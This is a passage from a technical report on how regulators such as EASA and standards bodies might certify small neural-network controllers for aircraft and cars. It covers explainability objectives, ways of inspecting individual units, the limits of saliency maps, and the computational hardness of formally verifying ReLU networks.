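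For EXP-02, EASA names three goals that explanations should at least support: a stronger link between input and output, detection of residual bias, and the absence of unintended behaviours. The centreline network illustrates all three. Its formula links every offset to a command. It has a residual bias, a systematic slant that remains after training, because it treats large offsets on the right differently from those on the left. The unintended behaviour is the wrong turn. Because the formula is complete and short, a reviewer who corrects that fault can also be sure that no others remain.

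That last step is the hard one for a larger controller. A reviewer who finds one unintended behaviour in Lechner and colleagues' complete system cannot tell from the explanation alone how many remain. A claim that none remain covers every input in the ODD, and EASA does not explain how a method that displays a model's workings would establish it.

### Methods without a pass mark

EXP-03 lets the applicant choose the method. EASA lists examples from its 2021 study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. Some of these methods explain a convolutional network as a whole. Filter visualisation displays a filter's weights as a small picture, which might show a person that the filter responds to vertical edges. Another technique finds the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, and generative methods create such inputs.

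Other techniques on the list explain a single output. Besides saliency maps, they include activation visualisation, which shows how strongly the units responded to the input, and local approximation, which fits a simple model that approximates the network near that input. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies to local approximation, although the simple model only has to match the network over a small region.

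EASA calls this material illustrative and notes that it applies particularly to computer vision with convolutional networks. It therefore suits the large front part of an NCP better than the 19 units. The claim of inspectability rests on plots of a unit's state along a route, which seem closest to activation visualisation. Each point on such a plot belongs to one moment of one drive, and the researcher has to infer from many such moments what the unit does in general. In EASA's terms, this uses output-level explanations as evidence for a claim about the whole model.

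Under EXP-03, a certifier would have little basis for rejecting an application, because the applicant complies by documenting methods that satisfy needs it described itself under EXP-02. DO-178C, in contrast, requires tests to run every statement of the code at level C. The concept paper sets no comparable threshold for explanations and no limit on the number of units or parameters, so a developer gains nothing under its wording by keeping the controller small. EASA expects research to produce better techniques, which may allow it to write further objectives.

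Critics have similar doubts about learning assurance. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports that they accept the W-shaped process in general but argue that applicants can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and others not at all.

### Confidence, monitoring and recording

EXP-04 calls for a measure of how reliable an output is, but the NCP's motor neuron supplies only a steering command. A developer could train several controllers separately, run them side by side and treat disagreement between them as a sign of low confidence. The NCP's small size would help, since five complete copies of the 2020 system would have 375,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the convolutional network that Lechner and colleagues used for comparison. But a person trying to understand every unit would have 95 to study, and would also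 need to know how the copies fail together.

The monitoring objectives treat range and distribution separately because an input can be within the permitted range and still be unusual. For example, an aircraft 6 metres off the centreline is inside a domain that allows offsets of up to 10 metres. But if aircraft at one airport are regularly that far off, and the training data came mostly from offsets under 2 metres, the inputs as a group no longer resemble the data behind the performance claim. EASA wants the system to detect departures from both the range and the distribution, as well as outputs outside the performance boundaries and low confidence.

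EASA has three uses in mind for the recordings. The organisation that operates the system would use them to check that the system remains safe in service, and the applicant would use them to look for drift from the original ODD assumptions. Accident investigators would use them to reconstruct what happened. For an airborne system, this means storing the data in memory that survives a crash. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue for as long as it operates.

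The expected recordings must let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. EASA does not specifically mention internal states, which matter for a recurrent controller because two identical images can lead to different commands. The controller is small enough that a recorder could easily store the full internal history of its recurrent part. Nineteen states of four bytes each take up 76 bytes per image, or about 8 megabytes an hour at 30 images a second. If the recorder also stored the camera images or the 32 features, an investigator could restart the controller from any recorded moment and reproduce what it did, even without knowing what any of its units does.

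### When an applicant has to explain the model again

Developers may want to reuse an approved model elsewhere. Issue 02 has a table that shows which objectives they must then address again and where they can take credit for evidence from the earlier project. For the explainability objectives it comes to this:

| Change | EXP-01 and EXP-02 | EXP-03 | EXP-04 to EXP-09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different installation | earlier evidence | again | again |
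| Different application | again | again | again |
| Different development environment | earlier evidence | again | again |
| Different inference platform (the hardware and software that run the model in service) | earlier evidence | earlier evidence | again |

A different installation may change the boundaries of the ODD, which is a good reason to re-examine the explanation methods. A technique that worked for images of dry concrete may be less informative in snow. The people who need explanations stay the same unless the application changes, so EXP-01 and EXP-02 need revisiting only in that case.

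The bottom row is more doubtful for liquid networks, whose states depend on how many steps the onboard computer takes to solve their equations. If engineers reduce the number of steps so that the controller can run on a slower processor, every unit responds differently, and descriptions that researchers wrote for the old version may no longer hold. EASA requires applicants to address the implementation objectives again on a new platform, but EXP-03 concerns only the choice of explanation methods, and the same methods may remain suitable. Anyone who offered the descriptions themselves as safety evidence would need to apply those methods to the new version and compare the results.

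### From concept paper to rules

EASA has since begun to turn its objectives into regulation. Its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026) and responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that sets requirements for high-risk systems. EASA expects the proposed specifications to maintain the current level of safety and to form a framework that it can extend to other areas of aviation. The Act's article on transparency requires that organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A developer could meet this requirement for explainability without making the network inspectable.

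AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* describes where EASA's AI proposal stood in September 2026. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Public comments closed in March, and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Because the specifications were still only proposed, an applicant with a neural controller would have to settle many details with EASA project by project.

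On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 automation and symbolic AI (systems built on explicit logic and knowledge). In its announcement, EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and called this the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The new scope covers controllers that learn by trial and error and aircraft that fly without a person present, both natural uses for a small network on a drone. The rules now being developed are based on Issue 02, so binding requirements for such controllers are further off.

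At the Asia-Pacific conference, EASA described transparency as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The same paper suggests questions that authorities could put to applicants about the boundaries of the operating domain, the selection of data, the evidence for generalisation and robustness (the subjects of an EASA research project called MLEAP), and the detection of problems in service. Explanations appear once, in a question about the human role. None of the questions is about what the parts of the model do. The paper is a short summary for other regulators, so this omission does not cancel EXP-03, but it does suggest what EASA considers most important.

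### The draft industry standard

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is still working on the standard it took on after its statement of concerns, which will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the publication target. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to set out industrial best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

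The scope of the seventh draft resembles the limits EASA has set. It covers models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not adapt afterwards, and developers may not use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above level C. SAE International and EUROCAE leave reinforcement learning to a second issue. The first issue also excludes human factors and information security, so it will not settle what a pilot should be told about a model's output.

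The SAE International and EUROCAE committee starts from the same difficulty as the supporters of small networks, but it sets system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process instead of asking developers for a design that people can understand. It calls this approach performance-based because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

For a neural controller, this would mean specifying how large a steering error is acceptable and how often it may occur, then showing that the finished model stays within those limits. Whether a reader can understand the network's units would not directly affect the result. The approach can work where nobody can write low-level requirements, as with camera images, but it then depends heavily on the test data. For example, the centreline network would have an excellent average error on a test set with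 hardly any offsets beyond 5 metres to the right.

The committee's own documents describe AI systems differently. EUROCAE attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to them, which does not fit the frozen models within the draft's scope. The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The presentation's view is more useful for certification because it lets an assessor check one fixed version of the model against its requirements.

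### The FAA and the road-vehicle standards

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for the agency's own work and sets no objectives for applicants. It relies on existing aviation safety requirements and industry standards, and recommends introducing AI gradually so that experience with lower-risk uses can inform later approvals. It emphasizes assuring that a system behaves safely, and it does not make approval conditional on understanding individual units. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current methods of verification and validation. It starts from the premise that nobody is sure how to certify applications such as autonomous flight control with confidence.

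Other documents cover cars, and they matter here because the best-known NCP steers a car. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, addresses the risk that errors or inadequate outputs from an AI component will make the vehicle behave unsafely. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first issued in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It does not prescribe a technology or set a level of performance that counts as safe.

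Both documents are mainly about how the vehicle behaves. A developer could include an account of the 19 units as evidence, but would have to state which claim about the vehicle it supports. "This unit responds to left-hand bends" describes the network. It would become safety evidence if the developer could connect it to a claim such as "the car does not leave its lane in a left-hand bend within the ODD".

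### The first aviation projects

EASA worked out much of its approach in two studies with Daedalean. The first led to a 104-page report in March 2020, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. According to the report on the second study, EASA and Daedalean wanted to know whether neural networks could be used in safety-critical applications, whether anyone could guarantee their performance, and how far existing guidance such as DO-178C applied. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces the W-shaped process and the "learning assurance" framework to this work.

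The second study ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and supplied the explanation methods that EASA lists under EXP-03. These methods suit convolutional networks partly because Daedalean's systems interpret camera images. In Issue 02, EASA tries out the objectives on use cases that include Daedalean's visual landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing.

The FAA did its own study with Daedalean and published *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* in 2022. The study examined whether camera-based guidance could back up other navigation aids during a landing, and whether the W-shaped process could meet the FAA's needs as well as EASA's. A research report can show that a process is practicable, but it is not approval of a product.

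PilotEye, a traffic detector from Daedalean and the avionics manufacturer Avidyne, went further, with an application for certification at assurance level C in December 2021. A trained network searches camera images for other aircraft, and the system shows the pilot what it has found but does not steer. If it misses an aircraft, the pilot may still see it or hear about it from air traffic control, whereas a wrong command from a neural controller moves the pilot's own aircraft unless something intervenes.

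There is no clear sign that PilotEye has been certified. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, an undated Aviation Week article, Dubois reported that the first approved applications might be runway-overrun alerting and then traffic detection, within twelve months. He calls these systems AI but does not say that the overrun alerting contains a trained network. It would not need one, because a conventional program can compare an aircraft's speed and position with the remaining runway. EASA's September 2026 list of its recent deliverables and activities includes guidance documents, proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

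Most of the projects shown at EASA's conference that month also had little to do with steering an aircraft. AVweb describes three of the ten finalists in a competition there: a cockpit system that helps crews compare options, a tool that analyses safety reports, and an assistant for engineers who work on certification. The developer of the cockpit system stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions.

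In Daedalean's systems, trained networks interpret images, and a pilot or conventional equipment acts on the result. A neural circuit policy (NCP) both interprets images and steers, and the promise of unit-by-unit inspection covers only the steering part. Approval of PilotEye would therefore be a more useful precedent for the NCP's convolutional layers, which interpret the images, than for the 19 units that steer.

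## What inspection of a small network can and cannot show

EASA expects explanations to help show, among other things, that a system has no unintended behaviour. A developer who offers inspection of a 19-unit controller for that purpose has to argue first that people can say what each unit does, and second that this shows the controller does nothing it shouldn't. Researchers have produced a fair amount of evidence for the first claim and very little for the second.

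### Unit activity along the road

The evidence for the first step begins with maps that Lechner and colleagues published in 2020, showing the activity of every unit in their controller along the route. A second set shows each unit's time constant, so a reader can see where on the route the unit reacts quickly and where it reacts slowly.

Farsang and colleagues measured how closely each unit's activity correlated with the curvature of the road, ignored the sign of the correlation, and averaged the results over all the units in the network. A score of 1 would mean that every unit's activity was perfectly correlated with the curvature, positively or negatively. The 19-unit LTC network with NCP wiring scored 0.66 in summer and 0.64 in winter. With full connections it scored 0.66 and 0.70, so sparse wiring did not improve the score for this type of neuron. It did raise the summer score of the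 64-unit CT-RNN, from 0.40 to 0.57.

A unit with a correlation of 0.66 shares about 44 per cent of its variation with the curvature. The rest is related to something else, or to the curvature in a way that a correlation misses. Individual units also varied considerably around the average. The researchers had trained these networks to predict curvature, so units that feed the output should follow it in any network that works. The correlation confirms that the units are involved in the task, but it can't distinguish a unit that responds to left-hand bends from one that responds to the guard rail outside them. If every left-hand bend in the recordings has a rail, the two units produce the same map.

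### Removing or clamping a unit

A researcher has to interfere with a unit to learn what it causes. One way is to clamp the unit, which means holding its output at a fixed value, often its average over a recording, while the network processes the same inputs again. Another is to remove, or ablate, the unit by setting its output to zero. If clamping the supposed left-bend unit stops the network from steering left and changes nothing else, the result is causal evidence for that description, which a map cannot provide.

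The result still depends on the inputs, since removing the centreline network's far-right unit changes nothing at offsets below 5 metres.

Backup between units can also mislead a tester. Suppose two units each supply the full signal for steering left, and the next unit responds to whichever is larger. Clamping either one alone changes nothing, so a tester who clamps them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, but clamping both removes the signal. Ruling out such arrangements requires testing combinations, which is easier in a small network. For a given recording, a computer can test all 524,288 combinations of 19 units, including the 171 pairs, but 64 units have more than 10¹⁹ combinations.

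### A score for separate roles

Reading plots by eye is slow, and two readers may disagree. Wang and colleagues wanted a procedure that describes units automatically and scores how distinct their roles are. They first run the controller and record the state of the world and each unit's response at every moment. For a car, the state might be its distance from the lane centre and its heading error.

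For each unit they then fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in a prediction of the unit's response. The routes through the tree, called decision paths, serve as the unit's description. For example, one path might be "more than 0.2 metres right of centre, and heading further right", with a predicted response of 0.8. A controller on the road has no access to the true state, so the researchers also train a classifier to infer from the unit's response which path probably applies.

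The paper's most informative score is the mutual information gap. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, that one quantity reveals about another, and the gap compares how much the best unit and the next best reveal about a path. Suppose a path applies half the time, so that knowing whether it applies gives one bit of information. If the best unit carries 0.8 bits about it and the next best carries 0.3, the gap is 0.5. If both carry 0.8, the gap is zero and neither unit stands out as the one representing the path. The published formula also corrects for paths that overlap, such as "moving forward fast" and "moving forward slowly", and averages over all paths.

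Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of compact network with similar numbers of units on three tasks. The networks used reinforcement learning to balance a pendulum and to make a simulated two-legged cheetah run. They learned lane-keeping in the VISTA simulator from about 200,000 pairs of images and commands. The table uses figures from the paper and from another version of it, *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022). The table's last two columns measure description length, so lower is better.

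| Network | Gap, pendulum | Gap, running | Gap, lane-keeping | Paths per unit, lane-keeping | Conditions per path, lane-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 | 4.12 | 2.00 |
| Fully connected, no memory | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 | 4.88 | 2.36 |
| ODE-RNN (state follows a differential equation) | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 5.25 | 2.24 |
| CfC (closed-form liquid network) | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 5.50 | 2.43 |
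| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 | 3.88 | 1.94 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 | 4.25 | 2.06 |

The NCP has the largest gap in all three tasks, and in lane-keeping its gap is twice the LSTM's. This is the best quantitative support for the claim that its units have more distinct roles than those of other small networks. The closed-form network scores low, so developers who might adopt it for speed cannot assume that it is as clear as the NCP.

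Several details weaken the result as safety evidence. The researchers scored the whole recurrent state of the other recurrent networks but only the command neurons of the NCP, so they did not examine its interneurons. The lane-keeping figures do not include the spread between training runs. On that task, the GRU also had slightly fewer and shorter decision paths than the NCP. The NCP's best gap was 0.39, far below 1, the value for a network in which one unit alone carries all the information about each path.

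No people took part in Wang and colleagues' study. Its measures of length come from earlier experiments, in which readers took more time over longer rule lists and were less satisfied with them. Wang and colleagues report that the information gap ranks networks in much the same order as these measures do, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.77 for lane-keeping. But with only six networks to rank, a correlation would need to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

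Wang and colleagues, who include Hasani and Rus from the original NCP team, concede in an appendix that a learned behaviour can spread over many units, and that even in a small model it can be hard to tell which response goes with which behaviour. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that, in networks generally, studying single neurons reveals little when the information lies in combinations of them. This can happen even in a network of two units. If one unit outputs the car's offset plus its heading error, and the other outputs the offset minus the heading error, neither unit alone represents the offset, but half the sum of their outputs equals it.

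### Faithful descriptions and complete ones

A certifier needs the description of a unit to be both faithful and complete. It is faithful if it matches the mechanism, which means naming what the unit responds to rather than something that usually accompanies it. "This unit responds to left-hand bends" is unfaithful if the unit really detects guard rails. A description is complete if it holds throughout the ODD. In the centreline network, "this unit does nothing" correctly describes the far-right unit at every offset up to 5 metres, but it is incomplete for an ODD that extends to 10 metres.

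Maps and correlations give weak evidence of faithfulness, and clamping gives better evidence. None of these methods gives much evidence of completeness, because they all depend on recorded drives. Decision trees have the same limitation, since the researchers fit them to the states that the controller visited. A good lane-keeping controller spends nearly all its time close to the lane centre, so the recordings contain few of the large offsets and odd headings where a fault is most likely to have survived training. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their trees describe one moment at a time and can use only quantities that a person chose beforehand, which may not include the one the unit responds to.

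Figures from a much larger driving network suggest that a description can account for nearly all of a unit's activity and still be inadequate. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder into the driving model GTRS. This extra network re-expresses a layer's activity as a list of candidate concepts, only some of them active at once. The version they selected, with 256 concepts, preserved 99.5 per cent of the variance in the layer's activity, and the model then scored 0.497 on a standard driving measure. A version with 1,024 concepts preserved slightly less, 99.2 per cent, but scored 0.552. The share of activity that a description captures is therefore a poor guide to how much of the driving it captures. The missing half a per cent may matter a great deal if braking depends on it.

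To rule out unintended behaviour from descriptions of each unit's role, an assessor would therefore also have to know that whatever the descriptions leave out is harmless everywhere in the ODD. A reader could calculate every command from the centreline network's formula, but not a steering angle from nineteen phrases such as "active in left-hand bends".

### Two simple units that misbehave together

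Even faithful descriptions of every part may not describe the whole. Imagine a controller that uses two units, a and b, to correct drift to the right. At each time step, with x as the newly detected drift, they update as follows:

a(new) = 0.5·a + 0.6·b + x

b(new) = 0.5·b + 0.6·a

The outputs of units a and b both stay between 0 and 1, and the controller steers 5·(a + b) degrees to the left. An inspector clamps b at zero and sends in a brief drift signal. Unit a responds and then halves at every step. The inspector next drives b by setting a by hand, and b also halves at every step once the signal stops. The inspector correctly notes that a registers drift, that b smooths the response, and that both retain the signal only briefly.

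The inspector then connects the two units and sends in a drift of 0.1 for a single step. The command starts at half a degree. Because each unit keeps half of its own value and receives 0.6 of the other's, the sum a + b grows by 10 per cent at every step. After ten steps the command is only 1.3 degrees, which looks like a reasonable correction. After 32 steps, about one second at 30 images a second, it reaches the maximum of 10 degrees left and stays there, even though the drift ended after the first step. Hasani and colleagues' proof that LTC states stay within limits would not rule out a fault like this.

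If the connection from b to a had a strength of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the pair's response would fade by about 8 per cent per step and the controller would recover. The inspector would write the same notes for both versions.

An engineer who looked at the two equations together would quickly find the fault by calculating the pair's growth factor. Supporters of small networks can fairly argue that inspection should include this calculation. The S-shaped functions in an NCP's synapses make it harder, but engineers can replace them with straight lines near a chosen operating point. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) does this for networks without memory, and uses the result to trace how small input changes excite each unit and how each unit then affects the output. The result is valid only near the chosen point, however, and an ODD contains a vast number of points.

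### The worm with a known wiring diagram

The nervous system of *C. elegans* is a small network of 302 neurons whose parts people have known for decades. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) provides a nearly complete wiring diagram. *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes* (Cook and colleagues, 2019) extends and revises it for both sexes.

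The wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has led to discoveries. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (2017), Yan and colleagues used the diagram to calculate which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. The list included PDB, a neuron nobody had linked to movement. When they destroyed it, the worms' large body bends changed.

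But behaviour does not follow directly from the wiring diagram. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to stimulate neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what would be expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also communicate through molecules released outside the synapses, which a wiring diagram does not show. The diagram also omits the strength of each connection and often does not show whether it excites or inhibits.

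Simulations have to fill these gaps by fitting to data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, reproduced the worm's zigzag movement towards an attractive target after adjusting the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The result covers one behaviour and did not come from the wiring alone. The NCP's wiring doesn't determine what the network does either, since the same circuit can make a worm back away from a tap and, with the new settings in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, control a robot.

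Supporters of neural circuit policies (NCPs) can rightly point out that an artificial network, unlike the worm C. elegans, has no hidden molecules, and that its developers know every connection strength exactly. The worm therefore gives no reason to think that an NCP is unknowable, but it does undermine the assumption that behaviour is easy to predict when a network has few parts and known connections. With the trained weights, anyone can run an NCP and see what it does, but each run is a test that shows its behaviour for only one sequence of inputs.

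### The features that feed the units

All of this assumes the inspector knows what goes into the 19 units. Alexander Amini, one of the NCP's developers, says in MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* that the convolutional layers only process the visual data to extract structural features. IST Austria describes the same layers as deciding which parts of the image are interesting and important. By that description, they make part of the driving decision. If they respond to a seam of fresh tar as they would to the edge of the lane, the car can follow the tar even though all 19 units work exactly as described.

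The usual evidence about these layers is the saliency map. Farsang and colleagues used VisualBackprop, which averages the outputs of the filters in the deepest convolutional layer, enlarges the result to the size of the layer before, and multiplies it by that layer's average. It repeats this back to the image. Regions that activate filters at every depth appear bright on the map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) devised a simple check for methods that map which parts of an image matter to a network's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again. A map that explains what the network learned should change drastically, but for some popular methods it hardly changed. Those methods were largely picking out edges in the image, which look convincing to a person whether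 or not the network uses them. In a second check, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Some methods again produced much the same maps as they did for networks trained on the correct labels, while others passed.

VisualBackprop fails a version of this check because its calculation stops at the convolutional layers. Even if an engineer replaced the 19 trained units with random ones and the car drove off the road at once, the map for a given image would be identical. The maps can suggest which parts of the image the features respond to, but they can't confirm that the steering depends on those parts.

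Farsang and colleagues also compared maps with and without noise in the image, and found that those of the 19-unit LTC network with NCP wiring changed the least. This is evidence that its convolutional layers are stable, but a map could be wrong even if noise doesn't change it.

Motzkus and Bernhard, who used a different method, give further reasons for caution. A unit may respond to lighting or weather, which no highlighted region can represent. It may also respond to the whole arrangement of a scene, or to an input other than the camera, such as speed. In GTRS, the convolutional layers' structure also tended to brighten the centre of the map regardless of content.

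Another approach is to replace the convolutional layers with something easier to interpret. *Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024) connects an NCP to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and can rebuild an approximate image from them. A person can change one number and see how the rebuilt image changes, and the paper adds a tool that automates these changes. If changing one number widens the road and changing another darkens the sky, a person can check what each number represents. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the same kind of compression for a driving controller, and groups similar images so that people can interpret each group by its associated steering action.

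This is better than 32 features with no agreed meaning, and it makes Rudin's preference for meaningful inputs easier to satisfy. However, the rebuilt image contains only what the autoencoder retained, and autoencoders of this type tend to blur fine detail. A thin cable or a distant pedestrian may therefore be missing, and the person adjusting the numbers would have no way of noticing.

### What readers do with a clear model

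Inspection also requires an inspector who notices the fault. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that had either two or eight inputs. Some could see that the model was a plain weighted sum, while for others it was a black box. The predictions were the same in every version.

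People who saw the clear model with two inputs were best at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely than other participants. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake than people who could not. The researchers suspected that seeing the extra information overloaded people.

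Certification engineers are trained, have weeks where these participants had moments, and look for faults in the model itself rather than judging one prediction at a time. The experiment is still a problem for the argument from inspection, because it found that people's ability to follow a model can improve while their ability to catch its errors declines. The measures that Wang and colleagues borrowed concern reading time and satisfaction, so they bear only on how well people can follow a model.

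A more relevant experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could train several NCPs, some on data altered to produce a known fault, such as a wrong turn in one rare situation. They would give one group of engineers the unit maps and decision trees and another group the same hours with a simulator, then count the faults each group found. None of the NCP studies described here includes such a test. Hasani said the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. Without a test, an assessor can learn from this what the designers were able to describe, but not which faults they would have found.

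### Larger networks and retrained ones

Hasani also said that larger models could not reach this degree of interpretability. Interpretability research on larger models has since advanced, but there is still relatively little of it for robotics, as *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted. That paper also described an earlier attempt to match a policy's behaviour to logic rules as small in scale. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies neurons in large robot policies that correspond to concepts used in control, partly by manual inspection, and adjusts their activity while the robot works.

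Motzkus and Bernhard's results are the most useful here because they are the kind an inspector hopes to find. Several concepts in GTRS respond to a car ahead. The researchers replaced such concepts with their average values, one at a time, and measured how much the model's scores for each possible path changed. Replacing one concept changed the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because a car close in front often means a queue at a junction, and the model had learned to use the car as a sign of the light. This would mislead the model if the car in front ran a red light. In a second model, called iPad, removing the rear camera made no difference to the units' activity, so the system had a sensor it did not use.

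Neither discovery required a small network, so inspection can also be useful for controllers with more than 19 units. But Motzkus and Bernhard say that labelling every unit is "generally not feasible" in these larger models, whereas a person can inspect every control unit in an NCP. In both cases, a suspicious unit gives engineers something specific to test, such as a junction where the leading car ignores the light. Finding such a fault is a solid result, but finding none proves little unless the inspectors have shown that they would have recognised one.

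An inspection also applies only to the network inspected. Wang and colleagues trained every network for the pendulum and running tasks five times from different random starting weights. The NCP's information gap varied only moderately between runs, so how separate its roles are seems fairly repeatable. They do not report whether the same unit takes the same role each time. In one running controller, "command neuron 3" was most active when the cheetah was about to trip, but it may do something else in another copy. Farsang and colleagues also trained five copies of each network, and compared their errors but not the roles of their units. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) found in *Convergent Learning* that image recognition networks with different starting weights reliably learned some of the same features, while other features did not recur.

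A certifier who approves one frozen controller does not need its units to keep the same roles after retraining. But a developer who retrains it, perhaps to add winter roads, must check the old descriptions before reusing them, because evidence about one version provides little evidence about the next. For the control part of an NCP, this means examining 19 units again, which is far more practical than examining thousands. The convolutional layers will have changed too, and having few control units does not reduce the work of checking those layers.

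## What mathematical proof can show, and how far small size helps

Inspectors who work from recorded drives learn little about inputs missing from the recordings. Formal verification covers those inputs too, because it proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. An engineer specifies the set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that none of the inputs leads to a forbidden output. The verifier may instead find a counterexample, an input that does lead to one, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. It may also run out of time before it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

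### A proof about two units

The centreline network's units apply the function max(0, s) to their sums. Engineers call it the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Two such units are enough to show how a verifier works:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output stays between 0 and 1 for every x from 0 to 2. Tests cannot prove this, because they can't cover infinitely many values of x.

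The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies between 0 and 2, so does relu(x). x − 1 then lies between −1 and 1, so relu(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. An output of 2 would require x to be 2 in one unit and at most 1 in the other. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not track that both units receive the same x.

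A verifier can find the exact range by splitting the problem according to which units are active. Here x is never negative, so relu(x) always equals x. When x is at most 1, the unit relu(x − 1) is inactive, so f(x) = x and the output runs from 0 to 1. When x is above 1, that unit is active, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range is therefore 0 to 1, which proves the claim.

Splitting takes a lot of computation, so many modern verifiers first try to enclose each undecided unit between straight lines. For x from 0 to 2, relu(x − 1) is never below x − 1 and never above x/2. Hence f(x) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. This proves the claim without a split. The limits depend on which lines the verifier uses. If it used 0 as the lower line for relu(x − 1), which is also valid, its upper limit on f(x) would be 2 instead of 1.

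### Why the cost can double with each unit

As long as the same units are on, a ReLU network is a linear function of its inputs, and linear programming, a fast standard method, can determine whether it reaches a forbidden output. But each unit that could be either on or off within the input range can double the number of cases to check, so n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identified this growth as a major obstacle.

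A network of 19 ReLU units has at most 524,288 on/off patterns. A computer checking a thousand a second would finish in about nine minutes, so small size is an advantage. With 300 units there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Verifiers avoid checking most of them, because some patterns are impossible and linear bounds rule out others, but nobody can guarantee in advance that this will eliminate enough of them.

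No method is likely to avoid this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. A problem belongs to the class NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

In verification the question is whether a counterexample exists. This problem is in NP because one linear program can quickly confirm a counterexample once its on-off pattern is known. To show that it is also as hard as any problem in NP, it is enough to rewrite a known NP-complete problem as a question about a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the annual competition for verifiers that does this with 3-SAT,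 the problem of finding values of true and false that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

In the rewriting, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For the clause above, the unit relu(c − a − b) gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network computes relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) for every variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. This takes one unit per clause and two per variable, the same number as in the competition's networks. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

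NP-completeness describes how quickly the work of verification grows with network size in the worst cases. It doesn't imply that any particular small network is hard to verify. Nineteen units are enough to encode nine clauses over five variables, but a person could try all 32 combinations of true and false by hand.

### Collision avoidance and the Reluplex result

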